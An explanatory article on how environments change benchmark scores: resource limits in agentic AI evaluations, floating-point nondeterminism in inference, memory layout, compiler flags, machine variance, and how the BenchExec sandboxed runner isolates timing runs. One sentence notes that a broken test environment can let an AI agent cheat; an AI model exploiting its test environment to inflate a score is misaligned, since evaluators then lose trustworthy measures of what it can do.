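# Hardware and software variance in AI benchmark scores, and what sandboxed third-party runners can control

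## What is the environment of a benchmark, and how can it change a score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring them. Engineers have long used benchmarks to compare the speed of processors and programs, and AI developers now use them to compare how many problems models solve. A benchmark's environment is everything it runs on or through other than the thing being tested: the hardware, operating system, compiler, software libraries, limits on memory and time and, for an AI model, the software and company that deliver the model's output to users.

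A benchmark score depends partly on the environment, though people tend to read it as a property of the model or program alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showed in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) that how the machines are set up can move a score by more than the few points that often separate the top models on a leaderboard. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, Anthropic measured a gap of 6 percentage points between the tightest and the loosest resource limits.

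### Three kinds of benchmark

A timing benchmark runs a program and measures how long it takes, or how much work it completes per second. A program that sorts a million numbers produces the same sorted list on a cheap laptop and on a large server, but the time differs, so anything that slows the machine down worsens the score. Whether this is a fault depends on the benchmark's purpose. A buyer choosing between two processors is testing the processor, but for a programmer comparing two versions of the sorting program, the processor is part of the environment.

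An answer-grading benchmark puts questions to a model and marks the replies. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 science questions with four possible answers each, and a short program extracts the letter the model chose and checks it against the key. Differences in the arithmetic of the machine running the model, or in the operator's settings, can change which letter the model chooses. Anthropic describes such tests as ones where the runtime environment plays no part in the score, but this is true only of the machine that marks the answers, whose speed doesn't affect the result.

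In an agentic benchmark, a model works on a computer over many steps. It writes programs, installs libraries, runs tests, reads the error messages and tries again, and at the end a script checks whether the task is done. Terminal-Bench works this way, as does SWE-bench, in which models fix bugs in real software. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects their results, a Terminal-Bench score is the percentage of tasks solved, usually averaged over several runs of the full set. The model works through an agent program, such as Claude Code or Codex CLI, which relays its commands to the terminal. The choice of agent program affects results so much that the leaderboard gives a separate score for each pairing of model and agent program. The agent program is therefore part of what is being tested, not part of the environment.

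An agentic benchmark uses one set of machines to compute the model's output and another to run the model's commands. Problems with either set can lower the score. For example, if a machine executing the commands runs out of memory during an installation, the model fails the task even if it could otherwise have solved it.

### The layers of the environment

From the processor up to the host, the layers are these:

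- The processor (CPU) executes a program's instructions, and processors differ both in speed and in the instructions they support.
- Memory holds the data in use; its speed affects how long the processor waits, and its size limits what fits.
- The GPU, a chip that performs many calculations at once, does most of the arithmetic of a large AI model.
- The operating system shares the machine among programs, and its core, the operating-system kernel, schedules processes and manages memory.
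- The compiler translates source code into machine instructions, and the same source can come out faster or slower depending on the compiler and its settings.
- Libraries are ready-made code that other programs use, including GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU.
- Resource limits cap the memory, processor time and minutes that a task may use.
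- The inference engine is the software that runs a trained model to produce output; vLLM and SGLang are two common ones.
- The host is a company that serves a model to others through an API, an interface that programs call over the internet.

Some of these layers change without anyone editing the benchmark. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) points out that the environments of agentic benchmarks drift after release because the outside software they depend on keeps changing. Other layers are hard to see. Someone who uses a model through a hosting provider usually cannot tell which GPU or inference engine produced the reply.

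Which layer matters most is unsettled and probably varies by benchmark. Epoch AI, drawing on its own work as an evaluator, thinks the machine an agent works on usually has little effect unless it is broken or lets the agent cheat. It thinks the choice of model host matters much more, especially for models whose weights are public. Anthropic's 6-point difference is compatible with this view because it comes from comparing the strictest and loosest resource limits on a demanding set of tasks.

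### How rounding can change a model's words

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the inference engine picks one. Under sampling, the engine picks at random according to those probabilities. Under greedy decoding, also called temperature 0, it always picks the most probable token. The chosen token becomes part of the input to the next step, so one different token early on can lead to a quite different answer.

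Greedy decoding should produce the same text every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, explains that it often does not, even when people run vLLM or SGLang on their own hardware. The underlying reason is the way computers store numbers.

Floating-point arithmetic stores each number as a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that places the point. In an example from Thinking Machines, a format with three decimal digits rounds 1230 + 23.4 to 1250, because the exact answer, 1253.4, needs five. Real formats round in the same way, but in binary. FP32, which uses 32 bits per number, has a precision of about seven decimal digits. BF16, a 16-bit format widely used for AI models, has only two or three.

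Because the computer rounds after each addition, the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a = 0.0016, b = 0.0027 and c = 1. In BF16, the next number above 1 is about 1.0078, so the computer rounds any result between the two to one of them.

- (a + b) + c: the two small numbers make 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043. That is just past halfway, so it rounds up to 1.0078.
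- a + (b + c): 0.0027 + 1 rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0016 again rounds down to 1.

The exact sum is 1.0043, so neither answer is right. In FP32, both orders give the same result for these numbers. This problem is called non-associativity, meaning that (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c).

A model's token probabilities are computed from very long sums, which a GPU splits among its many cores. A different type of GPU, or a different number of simultaneous requests, can change how the sums are split and therefore the order of addition. The resulting rounding difference is tiny and usually changes nothing, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first.

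Quantisation is a more drastic kind of rounding that stores or computes a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. A host that quantises a model alters the numbers the model learned in training as well as the rounding of the sums, so there is more reason to worry that the model's average score will change.

### Noise and systematic shift

For any benchmark score, one can write:

*observed score = expected score in a reference environment + systematic shift of this environment + noise*

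The expected score is the average over very many runs. Noise is variation between runs that averages towards zero as the runs accumulate. A systematic shift is a change in the expected score that the environment causes. Repeating the test in the same environment does not remove it.

As an invented example, suppose a model would average 60% in the reference environment. An evaluator tests it on a machine that lowers its score by 3 points, and scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging the evaluator's runs would then give the following results.

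| Number of runs | Standard deviation of the average | Where the average will fall 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 53.1% to 60.9% |
| 4 | 1.0 point | 55.0% to 59.0% |
| 100 | 0.2 points | 56.6% to 57.4% |

After 100 runs, the noise has almost disappeared but the full 3-point shift remains, so the evaluator has a very precise estimate of the wrong number. A single run could have landed on 60% by chance, but the narrow error bar after 100 runs excludes it.

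The table uses standard arithmetic, which Miller (2024) sets out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. The score on each question is a mean plus a random part that averages zero, and answering each question K times divides the variance of the random part by K. The standard deviation falls with the square root of K, so 100 runs reduce a standard deviation of 2 points to 0.2. But the mean is specific to one environment. Changing the memory limit or the host may change it, and more runs in the same environment will not reveal this.

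A noise level of 2 points is realistic. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models, each with two agent programs. Single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0. Short question sets are noisy too. When Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond with various prompts and temperatures, the averages ranged from 74% to 80%, and scores varied about as much when the set-up stayed the same.

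Switching to greedy decoding to reduce noise can shift the score. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one. Under sampling, its expected score is two thirds. Under greedy decoding, it correctly answers every question where that chance exceeds one half, which is three quarters of them. This removes the variation between runs but raises the score by about 8 points with no change in the model.

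The choice of questions in a benchmark is a separate source of uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Extra runs resolve uncertainty about the first, but only some of the uncertainty about the second. The choice of questions matters less when comparing environments, because the same questions appear in each.

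Whether a variation is noise or a systematic shift also depends on how the evaluator repeats the test. Anthropic's engineers noticed, but did not formally measure, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model's API responds more slowly when traffic is heavy. Always testing at the busiest hour makes this a systematic shift. Anthropic therefore recommends spreading runs over many hours and days, so that most of the variation becomes noise and averages out.

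To detect a shift, an evaluator has to run the same test in a second environment. With the invented numbers above, ten runs in each environment would give the difference between the two average scores a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, small enough to detect a 3-point shift. Such a shift would show only that the environments differ, since neither is inherently correct. The "true" 60% is the model's average score in the environment people have agreed to use as the reference.

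### Runners, sandboxes and the problem of comparison

A runner is the system that executes a benchmark, enforces its limits and records the result. AI developers commonly run benchmarks on their own models, while a third-party runner is operated by someone else. Epoch AI runs benchmarks as a third party, and governments have begun to support such work. According to Defense One (2026), NIST has opened an isolated testbed where researchers can evaluate models on data that the models should not have seen, beginning with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Outside evaluators can also now find official advice in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union.

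Runners often place the work inside a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine with set software, resources and network access. A virtual machine runs its own operating system on simulated hardware, while a container shares the operating-system kernel of the machine beneath it. Sandboxes began as a safety measure, since an agent that can run any code might damage the computer it runs on. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that they also make a test easier to move between machines. This makes them an obvious candidate for standardisation. If every evaluator used the same sandbox, one might hope that the environment would shift scores by the same amount everywhere.

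A standard sandbox may not be enough to make scores comparable, for two reasons. First, the sandbox encloses the computer on which an agent works, but the model often runs elsewhere, in a host's data centre, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that different hosts can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Second, an identical environment may not affect every model equally. If a memory limit lowers one model's score by 3 points and another's by 1 point, the gap between them changes by 2 points even though both took the test under the same conditions. It is still unclear which layers a sandbox can hold constant, and whether doing so would make scores comparable.

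## How much do processors, memory, operating systems and compilers change measured speed?

The effects of hardware and software are easier to isolate in ordinary programs than in AI models, because usually only an ordinary program's running time varies. Some of that variation has an obvious cause, such as a newer processor, but some comes from details that people rarely record, such as where in memory the program's data is stored.

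### The processor

Two processors with the same clock speed can run a program at quite different speeds. One reason is the cache, a small, fast memory on the chip that holds copies of recently used data. Reading a number from the fastest cache takes a few clock cycles, while reading it from main memory can take hundreds. *CAFS* (2026), a paper about a sorting method, timed its programs on an Intel Core i5-12400F, which has 48 KB of the fastest cache and 1.25 MB of the next level per core, plus 18 MB that all six cores share. A program that repeatedly uses 15 MB of data may run much faster on this chip than on one with 8 MB of shared cache, though the difference hardly matters for a program that uses 30 KB.

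A processor's clock speed changes as it works. The same Intel chip has a base speed of 2.5 GHz and can boost to 4.4 GHz while temperature and power allow. A short test may finish at the higher speed, but a long one heats the chip until it slows down. *CAFS* left the clock free to vary and reports the resulting noise as about ±5% across long runs. A program that always runs first, on a cool chip, gets a systematic advantage, so the variation is noise only if the heat affects all the programs alike.

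Processors also differ in their vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once. On Intel and AMD chips, the older SSE instructions work on 128 bits at a time and the newer AVX instructions on 256, so AVX can add eight 32-bit numbers in one step where SSE adds four. *WINIC* (2026), which describes a tool for timing individual instructions, reports that switching between the two causes a delay on some processors. The tool estimates its own overhead by running each test again with the loop body doubled. If the delay affects only one of the two runs, the comparison cannot correct for it, so WINIC starts with a warm-up run that puts the processor in the right state.

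### Memory

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data that can move between memory and the processor each second. It depends on how the memory is installed as well as on which parts the server has. *Taming Performance Variability* (Maricq, Duplyakin and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from CloudLab, a group of data centres that lends whole servers to researchers. On a standard bandwidth test, a newer type of server reached about 12 GB/s, while an older type reached about 36 GB/s.

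The newer servers had an extra memory module, which left the modules unevenly spread over the channels that connect memory to the processor. The test's data apparently ended up on a single channel. Removing the extra module from one server restored the expected speed. Running a certain other benchmark first also restored it, until the next reboot. The test ran at full speed on the same hardware under FreeBSD, an operating system that allocates memory in a different order from Linux. Because changing the memory modules, the preceding workload or the operating system was enough to fix the problem, it is hard to say which layer was at fault.

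Placement also affects measured speed on servers with two processors, because each processor has its own memory and reaches the other's more slowly. When Maricq and colleagues let the bandwidth test spread over both processors, average bandwidth fell by 20–25% and the standard deviation rose from about 80 MB/s to 8,000 MB/s. Binding the test to one processor at a time solved both problems.

Memory page size can also affect measured speed. The operating system hands out memory in pages, usually of 4 KB, and the processor keeps a small table of where recently used pages are. A program that uses more pages than the table can list has to wait while the processor looks up the rest. With 2 MB pages, each entry covers 512 times as much memory, which tends to help programs with large data sets. Some systems use large pages automatically and others only on request, so two machines with identical hardware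 can run the same program at different speeds.

### The operating system

The operating-system kernel interrupts programs to handle network traffic and disks, and it sometimes moves a program to another core, where the cache doesn't yet hold its data. *Long-term Monitoring of Kernel and Hardware Events to Understand Latency Variance* (2026) followed six applications and benchmarks on CloudLab for 3,000 hours. The causes it found for variation in response time include interrupts, automatic memory clean-up in Java programs, stalls inside the processor and the operating system's attempts to move data closer to the processor using it. Simple tuning shortened the slowest responses by up to 31%. Some causes mattered a great deal in one experiment and little in another, so a short trial could easily miss them.

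Security features also change timings. Address randomisation makes attacks harder by placing parts of a program at different memory addresses each time it starts, but this also makes running times vary. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that let one program read another's secrets. Operating systems added defences that take extra time, mainly when a program calls the kernel, so they slow programs that constantly read files or network messages more than programs that mostly calculate. Maricq and colleagues ended their data set on 1 April 2018, the day before CloudLab released system images with these defences, because a software update in the middle of the data would have looked like a change in the hardware.

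One test can also affect the next by leaving the caches, memory or disk in a different state. For *Avoiding the Ordering Trap in Systems Performance Measurement*, Duplyakin, Ramesh and colleagues ran benchmarks in both fixed and random order on more than 1,700 CloudLab servers over nine months, always starting from a fresh boot. Order shifted some results by 50% or more and could have altered conclusions in 72% of cases.

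Their tests of complete applications showed smaller effects. Order changed one result for memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory, by 5.3%, and the result for a neural-network operation by 0.46%, which is too little to matter in practice. The largest change was in uFS, a published file system, whose median score on one test fell by 16.8% when the order was random. It still scored more than twice as high as its competitor, so the published conclusion held. Duplyakin and colleagues examined 56 published sets of experiment code, and none randomised the order.

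### The compiler

A compiler's optimisation level controls how much it changes a program to make it run faster. At -O0 the compiler translates the code almost literally, at -O2 it applies a standard set of improvements, and at -O3 it adds more aggressive ones, such as copying short functions into the places that call them. Going from -O0 to -O2 can make a program several times faster, but the gain from -O2 to -O3 is much less certain.

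Other flags tailor a program to one processor. By default, compilers use only instructions that any recent processor in a family can execute, which excludes the newest instructions. The flag -march=native lets the compiler use every instruction the current machine supports. *An Attempt to Catch Up with JIT Compilers* (Poirier, Rohou and Serrano, 2025) cites earlier work that translated SSE loops into the newer AVX instructions, which doubled the loops' potential throughput. A program built with -march=native may crash on an older processor, so anyone who distributes one file for all machines usually gives up some speed.

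Improving a program's compiled code does not always make it run faster. Poirier and colleagues devised an optimisation that removed memory reads from compiled JavaScript programs. It cut reads by 1.5% on average and by more than 10% in several programs, yet the programs ran 0.03% slower on average. The processors were apparently already doing those reads early enough that they did not slow the programs down.

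The compiler translates a large program's source files separately, and the linker joins them into one executable in the last step of the build. The order in which it joins them does not affect what the program does, but it changes the memory address of almost every function.

### How memory layout can reverse a result

In *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* (2009), Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues tested whether such details could change the answer to an ordinary research question: does the GCC compiler's -O3 option make programs faster than -O2? They ran the 12 C programs in SPEC CPU2006, a standard set of processor benchmarks, on two Intel processors, a Pentium 4 and a Core 2. They also ran some of the tests on a simulated processor. They divided the time with -O2 by the time with -O3, so a value above 1 means that -O3 helped.

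They then varied link order and the size of the environment variables, neither of which should matter. For link order, they built each program 33 times, once in the default order, once alphabetically and 31 times at random, and ran each version five times at each optimisation level. Environment variables are short text settings that the operating system passes to every program when it starts. To change their size, the researchers lengthened a variable that the programs never used, 63 bytes at a time.

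For perlbench, a benchmark based on the Perl language, the ratio ran from 0.92 to 1.10 depending on link order, though elsewhere the paper gives a narrower range, from a 7% slowdown to an 8% speed-up. Two researchers who measured carefully could therefore disagree about whether -O3 speeds perlbench up or slows it down. On the Core 2, link order could change whether -O3 appeared to help or hurt in five of the 12 programs. The median program's ratio varied by 0.02 between its best and worst link orders on the Core 2, and by 0.08 on the Pentium 4.

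The unused environment variable had a smaller effect on most programs, with median spreads of 0.01 and 0.04. In the most extreme case, the result for a program called lbm ranged from a 12% slowdown to a 9% speed-up. The best setting differed between the two processors. The same problem occurred with Intel's compiler.

The most sensitive program was a tiny loop that added 1 to three numbers 65,536 times. As the unused environment variable grew, the loop's running time on the Core 2 often changed by about 33% and once by almost 300%. *How Not to Measure Computer System Performance* (2014) points out that even a username can have this kind of effect, because it is stored in an environment variable. Two colleagues who run the same program on the same machine from different accounts may therefore get different times.

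Mytkowicz and colleagues averaged the ratio over all 12 programs in each of 66 set-ups, and the average still varied by 7%. Of the 133 papers they surveyed from four leading conferences, 88 had a section on experiments, and none dealt with this problem satisfactorily. The median speed-up in the papers that reported one was 10%, which some of the layout effects could have produced or hidden.

### Why layout matters, and why repeating the test does not help

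A processor fetches memory in blocks called cache lines, typically 64 bytes long. A short loop may fit into one line or, if it starts a few bytes later, straddle two. Two pieces of data may also map to the same slot in the cache, so loading one evicts the other. Much of the processor's other hardware, including the part that predicts which way a program will branch, also depends on memory addresses.

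Using the simulated processor, Mytkowicz and colleagues traced differences in the speed of the program bzip2 to whether one frequently used loop fitted into a single cache line. The Core 2 has a feature that could produce the same effect, but Intel had not published enough detail for them to confirm that it did.

The researchers had more success explaining the effect of environment variables. The operating system places these in memory next to the stack, where a program keeps its temporary data, so a longer variable moves the stack. When the researchers fixed the stack's starting address, the variable's size no longer mattered, except in perlbench, which copies the variables into another part of its memory. In the slowest perlbench run, the processor held back reads ten times as often as in the fastest, in many cases because of an earlier write. This suggests that the delayed reads slowed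 the program, though the researchers could not prove it.

Repeating a run exposes none of this, because the link order is part of the program file and the environment variables stay the same as long as the same person runs the program from the same account. Mytkowicz and colleagues had also switched off address randomisation, so every repetition used the same layout. Each of their points had a narrow error bar around a reproducible value, but the values contradicted each other. In terms of the formula above, the layout adds a systematic shift, and more runs only measure the shifted speed more precisely. *Inference of Component Effect on System Performance* (2026) criticises researchers for often treating such differences as measurement error that will average out.

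Averaging works if the program's memory layout changes between runs. Mytkowicz and colleagues combined 22 link orders with 22 environment variable sizes and ran perlbench three times in each of the 484 set-ups. On average, the -O3 compiler setting made the program 0.7% faster, give or take 0.3 points, far less than the 8% or 10% that could be measured with a favourable layout.

### Changing the layout during a run

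Building and testing hundreds of versions takes a long time. *STABILIZER* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2013) samples many memory layouts in a single run. It moves a program's functions to new random addresses every half second, inserts random gaps into the stack, and gives each newly allocated piece of data a random address.

The running time is then a sum of many short stretches, each with its own layout:

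*T = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ*

A 15-second run goes through about 30 layouts. If layout alone makes speed vary with a standard deviation of 5%, and the layouts are independent, the standard deviation for the whole run is 5% divided by the square root of 30, or about 0.9%. The tool thus turns a systematic shift into random noise and averages most of it away. The remaining noise follows a bell curve, so standard statistical tests apply. The tool slows programs down, by 6.7% in the median case, but this doesn't distort a comparison of two versions if both slow down equally.

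Curtsinger and Berger used it to guard against layout effects when comparing optimisation levels in LLVM, another widely used compiler, on 18 SPEC programs. Going from -O2 to -O3 made a statistically significant difference to nine programs, but three of those nine became slower. Across all 18, the difference was not significant (p = 0.264, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time if -O3 had no effect). The difference between -O1 and -O2 also missed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.09). These results are averages over programs compiled with a 2012 version of LLVM, so -O3 may still help a particular program today. Layout effects can be much larger, since Curtsinger and Berger saw link order alone slow a program by as much as 57%.

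Few people could easily adopt this tool now. The original went without maintenance for years, and Rosbach's *Stabilizer*, a version for a newer LLVM, comes with a warning about crashes when code or stack randomisation is on. Improvised substitutes can fail without anyone noticing. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020) describes a signal-processing benchmark whose speed depended on where its data sat in memory. Requesting fresh memory before each measurement should have randomised the location, but the system kept returning the same addresses in an almost regular pattern.

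### Do these effects persist on recent processors?

These components change measured speed by several per cent. Poirier and colleagues tested an Intel Core i7-12700H from 2022, which has separate fast and energy-saving cores, and an AMD chip with Zen 3 cores. Before measuring their optimisation, they added its code to each program but never ran that code. This changed running times by about 5% in either direction. One program became 5.28% faster on Intel's fast cores, and another became 5.17% slower on the energy-saving ones. Neither change is plausibly due to chance.

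Address randomisation was on in these tests, so it evidently does not remove the problem. It moves a program's code as one block, in steps of whole pages, so every function keeps its position relative to the others and to the cache lines.

Other recent work also shows that code layout affects measured speed. *DeTRAP* (2024), a paper about a security technique, found that repeated runs of one program on a RISC-V processor differed by less than 0.1%, while layout changes shifted times by 1% or more. Judged by repeated runs alone, the measurement would seem at least ten times more reliable than it was. *How to benchmark* (2026) describes a gap of perhaps 10% between two implementations that should have been equally fast. The experimenters discovered that code alignment was the cause when they built 16 copies of the program that differed only in irrelevant constants.

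None of these tests repeated the 2009 link-order experiment on the same programs, so they can't show whether the problem has grown or shrunk. A measured speed-up of 2% or 3% from a single build is still weak evidence on a modern processor.

### Machines that should be identical

Two servers of the same model, running the same software, also differ in measured speed. Over ten months, Maricq and colleagues collected almost 900,000 measurements of memory, disks and networks from 835 CloudLab servers of six types. They excluded the most unusual machines, about 2% of the total, and then calculated the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

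The coefficient of variation was between 0.3% and 9.0% for 44 of 70 combinations of test and hardware. The lowest and highest values both came from network tests, with less than 0.1% for bandwidth and up to 29.2% for latency, which averaged about 26 microseconds in the most variable case. An estimated ten runs would be enough to measure the median to within 1% at a coefficient of 0.3%, compared with 240 runs at 9.0%. Adding one bad server to a group of nine raised the number of runs needed for memory tests from 10–33 to 54–68.

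Processor tests on the same platform varied even more. Duplyakin, Uta and colleagues timed nearly 1,800 servers for *On Studying CPU Performance of CloudLab Hardware* and found coefficients of variation of up to 150% on the worst of 12 hardware types. On that type, programs using 28 threads varied much more than those using one. Fixing the clock speed did not clearly help. The two supposedly identical processors inside each server usually matched, but in one case the first sometimes ran in a mode up to 15% faster that the second never reached.

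Commercial clouds have become steadier in some respects. *TUNA* (Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis, 2025) tested 43,641 virtual machines on Microsoft Azure over 68 weeks. The coefficient of variation was at most 0.17% for tests of the processor alone and 0.36% for disks. It was 4.9% for memory bandwidth, and roughly 9% to 14% for caches and for operating-system tasks such as starting a thread. Providers divide processor time strictly but often let customers compete for memory bandwidth and cache. The processor tests used simple calculations that hardly touch memory, which may be why their result differs so much from the CloudLab results.

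Small differences between machines can greatly change measured speed when they affect a choice the software makes. Freischuetz and colleagues tuned the PostgreSQL database on 30 identical virtual machines and then moved each machine's best settings to new ones. In 13 of the 30 cases, performance became unstable, sometimes falling by more than 70%. The database had estimated that two ways of running a query were almost equally fast, but one took about a hundred times as long. A slight difference between machines was enough to change which one it chose, much as a rounding difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens a language model picks.

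Differences between machines shift every result in the same way if the tester uses only one server, but they act as noise that averages out if the tests are spread over many randomly chosen servers. Freischuetz and colleagues found that even 68 weeks of tests on a single virtual machine did not capture the variation across the data centre.

### When compiler flags change the answer

In the cases so far, only the program's speed has changed, but compiler flags can also change the output of floating-point calculations.

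The best-known example is -ffast-math, which lets the compiler treat computer arithmetic as if it were exact. For instance, a program that sums a long list with AVX instructions keeps eight running totals and combines them at the end, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. GCC permits this reordering with -ffast-math, but not with -O2 or -O3 alone. The flag also lets the compiler assume that invalid results, such as zero divided by zero, never occur, so it may delete checks that a programmer wrote to catch them.

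Flags that target one processor can have a similar effect. Many processors have a fused multiply-add instruction, which computes *a × b + c* and rounds once, whereas separate multiply and add instructions round twice. For example, the exact product in 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 is 1.5129. With three significant digits, separate instructions round it to 1.51 before subtracting, which gives 0. The fused instruction subtracts before rounding and gives the correct answer, 0.0029.

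GCC uses the fused instruction by default when the target processor is certain to have it. Every 64-bit ARM chip has it, but the oldest 64-bit Intel and AMD chips don't, so GCC leaves it out of standard Intel and AMD builds, which must also run on those older chips. The same source code can therefore give slightly different numbers on an ARM server and an Intel one, or on the same Intel server when compiled with and without -march=native.

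Usually only the last digits differ. The difference can grow when a program subtracts nearly equal numbers, as here, or when it compares a result with a threshold and then takes a different path. The difference is also systematic, because a single-threaded program built in a given way normally produces the same digits every time. A test that requires an exact match with output from another machine will therefore keep failing when it is repeated.

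### Typical sizes

| Source of variation | Typical size | Noise or systematic shift? |
|---|---|---|
| Vector instructions | Up to twofold from SSE to AVX in suitable loops | Shift |
| Clock boosting and heat | About ±5% over long runs | Noise, but a shift if one program always runs first |
| Placement of memory modules | Threefold in one case | Shift |
| Spreading a memory test over two processors | Average 20–25% lower | Both, with far more noise |
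| Interruptions by the operating system | Tuning shortened the slowest responses by up to 31% | Mostly noise |
| Security defences | Depends on how often the program calls the operating-system kernel | Shift |
| Order of tests | From under 1% to 17% in applications, 50% or more in extreme cases | Shift if the order is fixed, noise if it is random |
| -O3 instead of -O2 | Often a few per cent or less, in either direction | Shift |
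| Memory layout (link order, environment variables, unused code) | Usually 1–10%, at worst 57% from link order | Shift within one build, noise across random layouts |
| Differences between identical servers | Coefficient of variation of 0.3–9% in most memory and disk tests | Shift on one server, noise across many |
| Compiler flags that alter rounding | Usually the last digits of the output | Shift |

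## What does a sandboxed runner control when ordinary programs are timed?

Many of the effects in the previous section arise because nobody controls which core runs a program, what else is running or what an earlier test left behind. A runner can control all three by sandboxing each test. In *Reliable benchmarking*, Beyer, Löwe and Wendler (2017) describe one such runner, BenchExec, which is open source and runs on Linux. They developed it to compare software verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that another program is free of a certain kind of error.

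Time limits make a verifier's score depend on its speed. In the 2017 International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), an answer counted only if the verifier used no more than 15 minutes (900 seconds) of processor time and 15 GB of memory. Processor time is the total time that all cores spend on a program, so four cores working for 10 seconds use 40 seconds. A verifier that needs 800 seconds on an otherwise idle machine meets the limit, but if other work slows it down by 22%, it needs 976 seconds and gets no points.

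BenchExec is meant for programs that run on the CPUs of a single machine, without a GPU, heavy disk use or help from other computers. It also assumes that the program is not trying to interfere with the measurement.

### One run, step by step

In an example from Beyer and colleagues, a tester gives a program 100 seconds of processor time, 16 GB of memory and one of the two processors in a server.

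BenchExec ties the program to that processor's cores and to the memory attached to it. If testers instead choose cores with taskset, the usual Linux command, the program can change that setting itself. Testers can also choose badly, because many processors present each physical core as two virtual cores that share circuits and cache (Intel calls this hyper-threading), and Linux numbers the virtual cores differently on different machines. On one of the developers' servers, cores with consecutive numbers share a physical core, while on another they don't. BenchExec reads the layout from Linux when it assigns cores for a batch of tests.

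The program then starts inside a control group, a Linux feature that treats a set of processes as one unit. Any process that the program starts joins the same group and cannot leave it, so BenchExec can limit and measure them all together. This matters because verifiers often hand part of their work to other programs, and the standard time command counts a helper process only if the main program waits for it to finish. In SV-COMP 2013, a verifier that ran several methods side by side appeared to use far less processor time than it did. The organisers discovered this only by chance and had to rerun the tests with a corrected version of the verifier.

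Control groups also fix several problems with limiting and measuring memory. The older ulimit command applies its limit to each process separately, so a program with ten processes can use ten times its allowance. It also limits the address space a process reserves, which can be much larger than the memory it uses. Other tools check memory use at intervals and miss short peaks, or add up each process's memory use and count shared memory more than once. With a control group, the operating-system kernel counts each page in use once and records the highest total. BenchExec also limits swap space, since a program could otherwise exceed its memory limit by moving data to disk, which is far slower to access.

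The runner also uses namespaces, which give a process its own view of parts of the system. Inside them, the program sees only its own processes and has a private directory for temporary files. It can read the machine's ordinary files and seemingly change them, but Linux saves the changes in a temporary location. This stops a run from using settings or stored results left by an earlier run, which would make the results depend on the order of the tests. The program also has no network access, so it cannot pass work to another computer, where the time spent would not be measured.

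Isolation also protects tests that run at the same time from each other. Beyer, Löwe and Wendler (2023) quote a script from an SV-COMP verifier that cleans up by killing every process named z3, minisat or yices. These are widely used solvers, programs that work out whether a logical formula can be true. Without a sandbox, the script could also kill solvers that other verifiers are using on the same machine, and those verifiers might lose points as a result.

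While the program runs, BenchExec regularly checks the group's total processor time, and the operating-system kernel enforces the memory limit. When the program finishes or exceeds a limit, BenchExec freezes the whole group so that no process can start another, sends every process a kill signal, and then unfreezes them. A simple kill command stops only one process and may leave others running, which would slow down the next test.

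BenchExec then reports time and memory use. The example program took 1.5 seconds from start to finish but used 2.5 seconds of processor time because several cores were working at once. Its memory use peaked at 130 MB. For a batch of tests, BenchExec also records the processor model, the amount of memory, the operating-system version, the environment variables, the limits and the full command.

Since the original paper, most Linux distributions have moved to a rewritten version of control groups. Gloster (2022) adapted BenchExec to it in *cgroups v2 Support for benchexec*.

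The sandbox slows the program very little because the program still runs directly on the machine's own operating-system kernel. A virtual machine also isolates programs but adds more overhead. BenchKit, another runner, starts a new virtual machine for every test, which takes 40 seconds on average. Beyer and colleagues estimate that doing this for the more than 400,000 runs in SV-COMP 2017 would have added 190 days of processor time.

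### How much do neighbouring programs matter?

Organisers with hundreds of thousands of tests usually have to run several on each machine at once. To measure how much these tests disturb each other, Beyer and colleagues ran the verifier CPAchecker on a server with two eight-core Intel processors. They limited each run to one virtual core and 4 GB of memory, and added up the processor time for the 2,414 tasks the verifier solved.

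| Change in the set-up | Total processor time | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs share a physical core instead of having one each | 16 to 25 hours | 53% |
| Eight runs on one processor instead of one, clock speed fixed | 16 to 20 hours | 22% |
| Eight runs on one processor instead of one, clock boosting on | 13 to 18 hours | 39% |
| Sixteen runs use the other processor's memory instead of their own | 23 to 24 hours | 6.8% |
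| Eight runs on each of two processors instead of on one only | 20 to 22 hours | 14% |

The hours are rounded, so the percentages don't match them exactly. The sizes of the effects depend on the machine and the program. In earlier tests on other set-ups, Beyer and colleagues measured effects of 41% from sharing a physical core and 11% from using the other processor's memory.

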